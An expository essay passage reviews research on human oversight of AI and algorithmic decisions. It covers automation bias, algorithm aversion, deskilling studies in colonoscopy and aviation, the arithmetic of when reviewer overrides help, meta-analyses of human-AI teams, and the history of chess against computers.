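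Psychologists call this pull towards a number one has already seen anchoring. Even a moderate weight on the AI's estimate can reverse a decision. If an expert first said 20%, then saw an AI estimate of 40% and gave it a weight of 0.44, the expert would end up at about 29%, above the 25% line. Yet a sensible person would give an equally good second opinion a weight of about 0.5, and research that Rosbach and colleagues cite finds that people usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Their stronger evidence of a mistake is that the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although they moved less.

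Expertise in the task generally helps. Very experienced radiologists reading mammograms were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and more experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight. The clearest contrast comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in arteries). Among scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI's marks but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, too few to conclude that long experience makes people immune to wrong advice, and the very experienced radiologists reading mammograms still got more than half of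 the cases wrong when the AI misled them.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public because of their military education and exposure to AI. The comparison can't show this, because the groups also differed in nationality and sex, and the public answered the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The public also got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, against 77% for the cadets. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, and neither predicted who followed wrong advice. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, so ability may still account for part of the gap. Background in AI is a doubtful explanation for the gap, since it made no detectable difference between individuals.

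### Is it the machine, or just the advice?

People also follow wrong advice from other people. To show that they defer to machines in particular, an experimenter has to present the same wrong advice as coming from a machine in some cases and from a person in others.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an AI system. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 in one version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the other, where only one was. The teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

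When the 5 was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark on average if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label added 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Their headline figure of 22% is this 0.30 as a share of 1.38. The unadjusted difference is about 14%. When the 5 was too generous, teachers were further off, averaging 1.93 points from the fair mark with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, but the difference between the labels was not statistically significant.

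The experiment therefore shows modest extra deference to a machine when it is strict, but not how many teachers deferred. Monash Business School's news article *AI blind spot* says the AI label "substantially reduced the likelihood of correction", but the researchers' main measure was the size of the remaining error. The article also highlights younger, better-qualified and technologically confident teachers as deferring most, whereas the researchers advise caution about these differences because some of the estimates overlap.

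Goulas and colleagues think teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. This explanation needs a direct test, because teachers were asked about competence only after the marking, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague even when the mark was harsh. The task was also easier than real marking, because the checklist made the answer almost obvious. Many points of error remained even so, which is perhaps more worrying than the difference between the labels.

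Other experiments have found no effect from labelling advice as AI or human. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians the same wrong advice under an AI label or a human expert's, and the label made no difference to their accuracy. In the aircraft experiment, neither the cadets nor the matched public changed their answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. The adviser's record had more effect on the cadets, who changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing. Much of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice, which a department would not eliminate by replacing the machine with a human adviser.

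People may also defer selectively, following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this "selective adherence" in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no extra deference to an algorithm over a human expert in any of them. In the second, with 904 participants, people followed advice more when it matched a stereotype, whichever source it came from. This pattern did not appear in the third, which tested 1,345 civil servants soon after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. This is plausible, but the direct evidence for selective adherence comes from the second experiment, whose participants were not officials.

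An average rate would hide a tendency to follow wrong advice more often for some groups than for others. Suppose an officer accepts a high fraud score for claimants with foreign names but double-checks the same score for everyone else. The officer's overall rate of following wrong advice could be ordinary, even if nearly all the wrongly suspended payments belonged to people with foreign names.

### Rejecting advice that is right

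Algorithm aversion can be as deadly as automation bias. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named algorithm aversion in a paper with that title. They let people choose whether a statistical model or a person would make forecasts, and their pay depended on the forecasts' accuracy. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human forecaster. Victor Riley's students did not react to failures in this way, possibly because they were also doing other tasks and switching off the aid would have added to their work.

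Kahn and colleagues report that participants rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Rejections of correct advice made up 45.1% of the easier AI rounds for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. These figures are hard to accept as rates of aversion, because the researchers counted every round in which the AI was right and the participant did not change the answer. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, as random assignment implies, participants kept their answer in roughly nine out of ten of those. Many of them must already have had the right answer. By this measure, the benefits officer would have rejected good advice 740 times, although the officer and the machine agreed in 600 of those cases. The officer actually rejected good advice 140 times, which is 70% of the 200 claims on which the officer was wrong at first and the machine was right. Kahn and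 colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

There is better evidence that professionals give good advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. But the same shadow on a scan is likely to mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A radiologist can therefore underrate the AI when it disagrees and still be too confident when it agrees.

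## Does relying on machines wear away the skill needed to check them?

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners, and they had gained much of their experience by reading scans without a machine's help. If software marks every scan first, the next generation may not get that practice. The worry dates back to 1983, when Bainbridge observed that the people supervising automated plants had once run them by hand. Those plants depended on skills that later operators would have no chance to learn.

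An overseer needs practice at a task to recognise a bad result, and automation removes that practice. The longer a machine does the work, the less able people become to notice its errors or take the job back. A handover that looks like a trial may therefore be close to permanent, which affects when it is safe to hand over a decision. Even if a department can switch off a fraud model in a day, it can't restore the judgement of officers who last assessed a claim on their own ten years ago.

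The argument that relying on machines wears away the skill needed to check them is too strong as it stands, because people can check some results they could not have produced. It also depends on how fast skills fade, and there is much less evidence on that than the public debate suggests.

### Lost, never learned or left unused

People use the word "deskilling" for several problems. Strictly, it means losing a skill. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) separates this from never building the skill, which it calls "upskilling inhibition". Adam Rodman, a Boston doctor interviewed for the New York Times article *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025), calls it "never-skilling". A person may also keep a skill but stop using it, like a driver who can still read road signs but only listens to the satnav. Recovering an unused skill is much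 quicker than learning it for the first time.

In 2026 Scientific American said that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers", and cited a survey in which 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills. But the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

That study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. In late 2021, four Polish clinics installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it.

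The researchers compared examinations done without the software before and after it arrived. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took, as Zhou (2025) also points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas, for reasons that adjusting for age and sex would not account for.

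The results with the software switched on are a further reason for doubt. An earlier trial of the same product had found that it raised detection by about 20%. If the Polish doctors had kept their old skill and gained that much, they would have found adenomas in about 34% of patients, but they found them in 25.3%. Detection was therefore lower than expected even with the software on, which suggests that something affected all the examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had already made the doctors in the unaided groups worse at finding adenomas.

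Even if the software caused the fall, these doctors probably did not forget how to find adenomas in three months. If their skill had kept falling by 6 points every three months, they would have stopped finding any within another year. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software, which would mean they still had the skill but were not fully using it.

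Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for a lasting loss of skill by studying colonoscopies that thirteen Norwegian doctors performed before using AI, while using it and after it was removed. The Norwegian figures count patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm and the Polish ones count patients with an adenoma, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

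| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later | Using AI on other days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Yes |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | No |
| 7 inexperienced, Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | No |

The experienced Norwegians ended roughly where they had started, but the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is removed.

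In a Japanese study, doctors who kept using AI did not become significantly worse at detecting adenomas without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years, with the software in half of its examination rooms. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors. Those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes this result but notes that the research team included developers of the software. Ordinary improvement over the three years could also have hidden a small loss of skill.

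A lapse in attention on days without AI fits all these results better than a lasting loss of skill. A busier clinic alone may explain the fall in the Polish study. None of the three studies included complete beginners, so they can't show whether someone who trains with the software from the first day learns to manage without it.

### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures.

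An overseer needs these thinking skills. A pilot who can land smoothly by hand but doesn't notice a failed instrument may never realise that it is time to take over. An airline that tested only hand-flying would miss this weakness.

Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that pilots keep these skills by mentally following the flight. If so, a person could watch a machine for years without losing much skill, provided they kept working out what it should do next. But this is a correlation, and pilots who daydream may already be weaker at such tasks. The researchers also tested each pilot at one point in their career, so they could compare kinds of skill but not measure how much any pilot had lost.

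### Practising against a machine

Chess players have used computers to get better at playing without them. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka studied this using a natural experiment. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were almost impossible to get in the Soviet Union until about 1989. If the computers helped, Western players should have pulled ahead after 1977 and Soviet players should have caught up after 1989.

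Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. That made a player about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal opponent who had no access. The effect is small, but it is an average over everyone in the region, including players who never owned a machine. The ratings came from tournament games between people, so the gain reflects the players' own skill.

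Other differences between the two regions could have produced the same pattern, so Gaessler and Piezunka looked for more specific evidence of the machines' effect. Early chess computers always opened the same way when they played White, so people usually took White when they trained. Their tournament results improved more with White than with Black. Only players weaker than the best machines then on sale improved, and those with few chess events nearby gained more. General prosperity in the West probably would not produce this combination.

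People playing against a chess computer still chose their own moves. A bad move brought a strong reply, and the player could see what had gone wrong and try again. *Ontological deskilling* summarises the usual explanation of skill loss, which is that people who delegate a task lose opportunities for "repetition, correction, and consolidation". A chess computer provides more repetition and correction than most players could get from human partners.

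Software may mark a polyp before the doctor has found it. The inexperienced doctors in Norway detected more polyps while they had this help, but the gain did not clearly last. Their later rate was 36.3%, compared with 31.9% earlier, but the difference almost vanished once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for changes in the patients and other factors. Three of the seven doctors also performed no more than 25 examinations in the final phase, so a modest lasting gain could have gone unnoticed.

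Software developers show a similar trade-off. According to ThePrint, a 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic found that people who handed whole tasks to an AI worked faster but learned less of the skill involved. This is evidence that they failed to learn a skill, not that they lost one they already had.

Players who had access to chess computers for training also became worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders, probably because a machine doesn't make the careless mistakes that a tired person does. An overseer who learns a job by studying a good machine's output could develop the same weakness, because they see thousands of correct answers and very few of the errors they will later have to catch.

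### Can an institution take the work back?

The strongest case for irreversibility is that staff turnover can remove a skill from a department even if no individual forgets it. Suppose a tenth of the officers in a benefits department leave each year, and their replacements learn the job with a fraud score already on the screen. After seven years, fewer than half the staff have ever assessed claims without the score. After 20 years, only about one in eight have, and the department may struggle to find anyone who can teach the others. A study lasting three months, or even three years, would miss most of this.

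Sometimes the lost skill turns out not to matter. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive who used to worry that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. But those surgeons still perform operations, so they get constant practice at noticing trouble, unlike an officer who only approves scores. Chehade's example is therefore better evidence that people can abandon an old technique than that they can supervise work they no longer do.

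Professional bodies have begun to treat the loss of skill as an ethical matter. In September 2026 the American College of Physicians published guidance on AI in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to epocrates' summary, *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), it presents deskilling as a risk that physicians are responsible for, as well as a problem with systems. The guidance is ethical advice and adds no evidence on how quickly skills fade. It also puts a heavy burden on individual doctors, who may have little say in when the software is on, as in the Polish clinics, where this depended on the date.

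Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, suggest testing people from time to time with the AI switched off and calculating

*drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between the tests.*

A negative result means that unaided performance is getting worse. Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only in a computer simulation, but the idea is sensible, and an institution could start measuring before it installs the machine. Without that first score, it would be in the same position as Casner and colleagues, who could not tell how good their pilots used to be.

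A scheduled test would miss people who still have the skill but have stopped using it, because most people pay attention during a test. To detect that decline, an institution would have to measure ordinary work on days when the machine is off, as the Polish researchers did.

Days without the machine would also give people practice, but some of the patients or claimants they see on those days would be worse off. For the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, AI raised the share of patients with a detected polyp by 7.6 percentage points. Switching it off one day in ten would therefore mean missing polyps in slightly less than one extra patient in 100. A hospital might accept that to keep its doctors able to work without AI, but none of these studies tested whether one day in ten would be enough.

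## Does a person with a machine decide better than the machine alone?

Days without the machine, which keep people in practice, are worthwhile only if those people improve on the machine's decisions. Much of the research tests whether people do better with a machine's help than without it, which is an easier question. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call that gain "augmentation" and reserve "synergy" for combinations that do better than both the person alone and the machine alone.

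Suppose officers working alone judge 80% of claims correctly, a machine judges 90% correctly, and officers using the machine judge 88% correctly. This is augmentation without synergy, because the machine improves the officers' work but the department would make fewer mistakes by running it unattended. Augmentation is the right measure where the law or the stakes rule out unattended use, since the department only has to decide whether to give its officers the machine, but a department that is free to remove the officers needs to know whether there is synergy.

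### The arithmetic of review

Take a decision with two possible answers, such as paying a claim or suspending it. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the reviewer's catch rate (the share of the machine's errors they repair) and *f* the false override rate (the share of its correct outputs they spoil). Then

*team accuracy = a + c(1 − a) − f·a.*

If there are only two possible answers, a reviewer who changes a wrong one always corrects it, but if there are more, the reviewer may replace it with another wrong answer.

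Suppose the machine is right about 90% of claims, and an officer has a catch rate of 30% and a false override rate of 5%. In 1,000 claims, the officer corrects 30 of the machine's 100 errors but wrongly overrides 45 of its 900 correct outputs. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%, even though the officer leaves 95% of the correct outputs alone, because the machine's correct outputs outnumber its errors nine to one.

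Review breaks even at

*f = c(1 − a) / a.*

For this officer the limit is 3.3%. If the machine improves to 99% accuracy and the officer still catches 30% of its errors, the limit drops to 0.3%, or one wrong override in every 330 correct outputs. Even for a reviewer who caught every error, the limit would be only about 1%. If the officer still wrongly overrode 5% of correct outputs, accuracy would fall from 99% to about 94%. In practice the officer would probably override less as errors became rarer, but would probably also catch a smaller share of them.

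A department can check the same condition without knowing the machine's accuracy. In a two-way decision, a reviewer improves accuracy only if more than half of their overrides are right. Only 30 of the 75 overrides by the officer above were right, so they lowered accuracy. A manager who only counts overrides can't tell whether a reviewer is improving decisions.

When some errors do more harm than others, a reviewer who lowers accuracy can still be worth having, provided that

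*c(1 − a) × harm per error repaired > f·a × harm per error introduced.*

At the officer's rates, review reduces total harm only if each error it repairs would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as each error it introduces. Suppose the officer may only lift suspensions. Every correct override then spares an honest claimant a wrongly stopped payment, and every mistaken one releases money to a fraudster. If a stopped payment does $2,000 of harm and a fraudulent one costs $500, reviewing 1,000 claims prevents $60,000 of harm and causes $22,500. If the machine were 99% accurate and the officer's rates stayed the same, the ratio would have to exceed 16.5. It is only 4 in this example, so review would do more harm than good. The result also depends on the officer being unable to suspend payments that the machine has cleared, because some of those suspensions would wrongly stop payments to honest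 claimants, which is the more harmful error.

### What doctors' overrides did

Real rates from seven sets of medical data can replace these invented ones. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*) collected studies in which doctors gave their own diagnosis, then saw an AI's, and then made a final decision. Five of the studies used a simulated AI. The rates in the table were calculated from the counts of right and wrong answers at each step.

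| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Catch rate | False override rate | Break-even false override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20.0% | 16.3% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
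| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11.2% | 24.6% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5.5% | 15.5% |

Doctors did better with the AI than without it in all seven studies. Doctors with the AI did better than the AI alone in only three, the same three in which doctors alone had been more accurate than the AI.

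The doctors in all four failures deferred to the AI too little, though Campagner and colleagues describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. In their data, the doctors reading knee scans caught a larger share of the AI's errors than the doctors diagnosing growths did, but they also overrode its correct answers almost four times as often. Knee-scan doctors who were wrong when the AI was right kept their answer in 238 of 284 readings, while those who were right when the AI was wrong gave up their answer in only 21 of 223. The other three failures show the same imbalance. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that radiologists give an AI's predictions too little weight.

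The large gain on spinal X-rays deserves some caution, because it rests on 288 readings. In 10 of the 55 cases where doctors corrected the AI, they had first made the same mistake. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the doctors looking at the image a second time.

### What hundreds of experiments found

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, shows the same pattern on a larger scale. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for experiments on people working with generative AI, read them and extract the results. The analysis updates itself as new studies appear, and in October 2026 it covered 420 papers.

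The experiments measured different things, including speed, accuracy and creative quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points around the average, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

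People with AI did better than people alone by a *g* of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), averaged over 1,955 results. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by a *g* of 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), averaged over 171 results. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, AI would add about five points to a person's score, but the pair would score 3.5 points below the better partner alone.

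These averages come largely from different experiments. Only 54 experiments tested the AI by itself, while 451 compared people with and without it, so most of this research can't show whether a person with the AI decides better than the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to 0.20. The gain over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. Results also varied widely for reasons other than chance, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office.

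The same researchers' 2024 analysis covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. It found a gain of 0.64 over people alone, but a loss of 0.23 compared with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The two sets of studies barely overlap, which makes their agreement more convincing. The loss is larger in the newer set, but the estimates are too uncertain to conclude that collaboration has got worse.

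The 2024 analysis also split the results by which partner was better alone. When the person was better, the combination beat both partners by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One research team had tested both situations with the same screen layout and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
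| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Malone gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The explanation fits the bird example well, since people who can recognise a species can also see when the AI has named the wrong one.

Human review can improve a weaker machine's decisions but worsen a better one's, partly because the better machine makes fewer errors for people to correct and more correct decisions for them to overturn by mistake. This is true even if people judge equally well in both cases. It has already happened in chess, where human input once improved on the machine's play but now makes it worse.

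The type of work matters too. In the 2024 analysis, combinations showed a loss on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options and a gain on tasks such as writing, although the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

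### Clinicians against formulas

Researchers were comparing expert judgement with mechanical rules long before modern AI. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 people released on parole in Illinois. He predicted how each person would do by counting how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in their favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

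The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book and found that the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every one. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later examined 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The mechanical method was clearly better in 64, about equal to the experts in 64, and clearly worse in eight. A gap counted as clear if it was at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues), the full report of that work, put the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10%.

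In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, but this did not give them an advantage. In a 1943 study, for example, counsellors predicted students' college grades after interviewing them and reading their test results and an eight-page personal record. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades predicted women's grades about as accurately as the counsellors did, and men's grades more accurately.

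Many professionals replied that they used both methods, so there was nothing to argue about. Grove and Meehl rejected this because someone deciding about a particular patient or prisoner still has to turn the facts into one prediction. Likewise, when a reviewing officer's decision on a claim differs from the machine's, the department must choose between paying the claim and suspending it.

Most of this research compares experts with formulas and does not test experts who review a formula's output. It gives good reason to doubt an expert who overrides a formula on general impression, but it can't rule out that the same expert would help by stepping in only rarely. Meehl accepted that some exceptions are justified. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should overrule it. The risk is that experts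 who are allowed to make exceptions will see grounds for them too often.

### When two partners can beat the better one

Campagner and colleagues turn the broken-leg problem into a mathematical condition. Suppose the machine is more accurate than the person, and the final decision follows them both whenever they agree. The pair is then more accurate than the machine alone exactly when the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. The doctors reading knee scans stuck to their own answer against the AI 440 times and were right in 46% of those cases. The doctors diagnosing growths did so 1,205 times and were right in 79%. The theorem does little more than restate what an improvement in accuracy means, but it is useful in practice because it shows that a hospital should count how often its doctors are right when they overrule the machine.

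How much a reviewer could add to a machine's accuracy depends on whether the two make mistakes on the same cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give an invented example of a doctor and a language model that diagnose the same 1,000 patients. Only the doctor is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. Someone who always followed the model would be right in 92.5% of cases, and someone who always chose the right side in a disagreement would be right in 98.5%.

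That leaves six percentage points to gain, but a second opinion does not guarantee them. Tossing a coin whenever the two disagreed would give 91.5%, which is worse than following the model. To beat the model, someone would have to pick the right side in more than 8 of every 14 disagreements.

If the doctor's and the model's errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%), about half the rate in the example. Some overlap is normal because certain cases are hard for everyone. In a 1986 experiment that Amoei and colleagues recount, 27 independently written versions of a computer program failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Language models may also pick up doctors' mistaken habits from the medical texts in their training data.

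A person and a machine can give more similar answers when one sees the other's answer first. If one copies the other, their agreement raises confidence without adding information. In a small sample of cases from one trial, a model that answered after the doctor repeated every diagnosis on the doctor's list 48% of the time. When the model answered first, its list included all of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time.

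Picking the right side in a disagreement also requires at least one partner to be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) study rules that combine two partners' answers using each partner's confidence. In their model, if the partners' errors coincide too strongly, no such rule can beat the better partner, because most disagreements then occur when both are close to guessing.

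They tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI that had labelled the same images. Pairs below the limit gained 4.2% in accuracy on average, while those above it gained 0.3%, which could be chance. Gains were also larger when one partner's confidence was a much better guide to its accuracy than the other's. A hospital can't easily calculate its own limit, because the simple formula is exact only when both partners do little better than guessing. The results don't apply to discussions in which the partners reach an answer that neither had at the start.

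### Pooling doctors and AI models

The best evidence that people can add something to a more accurate machine comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). The study used 2,133 written cases for which doctors on an online platform had given 40,762 sets of diagnoses. Five language models diagnosed the same cases. A formula then combined the doctors' and models' lists without human review, giving more points to diagnoses near the top of a list and more weight to sources that had done well on other cases.

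Adding one doctor's list improved every model's results, even though four of the five models did better than the average doctor. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor had included it in 30% to 38% of cases. Doctors and models also rarely gave the same wrong answer. When there are thousands of possible diagnoses, one that appears on two independent lists is probably right. Agreement doesn't offer the same advantage to an officer who must either pay or suspend a claim, because with only two options, any two wrong answers are the same.

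*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors who could consult a model as they pleased did much less well. Doctors with access to GPT-4, one of the five models that Zöller and colleagues used, had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trials used different cases and scoring, so their figures are not directly comparable. Together, they suggest that doctors can know things a model doesn't and still fail to improve on it when they have the final say. Some ways of arranging the work may preserve more of what doctors and models each know.

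The benefit of adding a doctor has probably shrunk since then, because Zöller and colleagues found the smallest improvement for the best model, and all five of their models are now old. They also regard the gains they measured as an upper limit, because editors chose the cases partly for their educational value and may have left out very common and very difficult ones. In a 2025 test that Margondai and colleagues describe, a newer AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 unusually hard cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The comparison favours the machine, because the doctors were generalists who could not search for information or ask a colleague. But a doctor who is right only 20% of the time could improve such a system's results only if they were very good at recognising when they were right.

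### Rare disasters

Average accuracy is a poor guide to the errors people fear most. In their 2024 paper, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may be worth keeping a person who prevents rare and very harmful errors, even if the machine is more accurate overall. The experiments they pooled were very unlikely to pick up this benefit. Some measured accuracy on 500 different images and others on as few as 15. If a machine makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 cases, a set of 500 has a 95% chance of containing none.

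Suppose this machine handles 100,000 cases and makes ten disastrous errors. A reviewer catches three of them but introduces 1,000 ordinary errors, which lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. If a disastrous error does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary ones, the reviewer has prevented three times as much harm as they caused. If they catch none of the ten, they have only added harm. Average accuracy on ordinary cases would be the same whether the reviewer caught three disastrous errors or none.

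Finding out which kind of reviewer a department has would take a very large test. Amoei and colleagues point out that it takes about 1,000 cases with known answers to find ten examples of a serious harm that occurs in 1% of cases. By the same reasoning, it would take about 100,000 cases if the harm occurs once in 10,000. They also calculate that, with the error rates in their example, a doctor and a model whose errors are in fact unrelated would pass a strict test of whether their errors overlap only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60% of the time with 20,000.

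Without such tests, a department has no good reason to assume that its reviewers catch disastrous errors. People are especially likely to miss rare targets, and the crew of the *Vincennes* caused a disaster by rejecting a correct identification. A disastrous error may be easier to notice if it is also absurd, but the cashier who believed that a paperback cost a thousand dollars missed an absurd error.

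People can also be good at noticing that a system is failing and getting it stopped, which case-by-case averages leave out. A faulty software update may cause the same error in 5,000 claims in a day. An officer who becomes suspicious after the first 50 and persuades the department to switch the system off prevents thousands of errors, even if they corrected none of the first 50. An experiment that scores each answer separately and gives participants no way to stop the machine would not measure this benefit.

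## What does chess show about when to defer to a computer?

Most experiments on people and machines test only one version of a machine. Chess players have competed against and alongside computers for decades while the programs improved, so their games show how the value of a human partner changed. The games also include some famous cases of a person giving in to a computer too soon.

### Giving up a game that could be saved

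In May 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played six games in New York against Deep Blue, an IBM machine that examined about 200 million positions per second. Kasparov won the first game. In the second, Deep Blue slowly pushed his pieces back, and he resigned after its 45th move, which attacked his queen with a rook. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that players on the internet soon found that he could have drawn.

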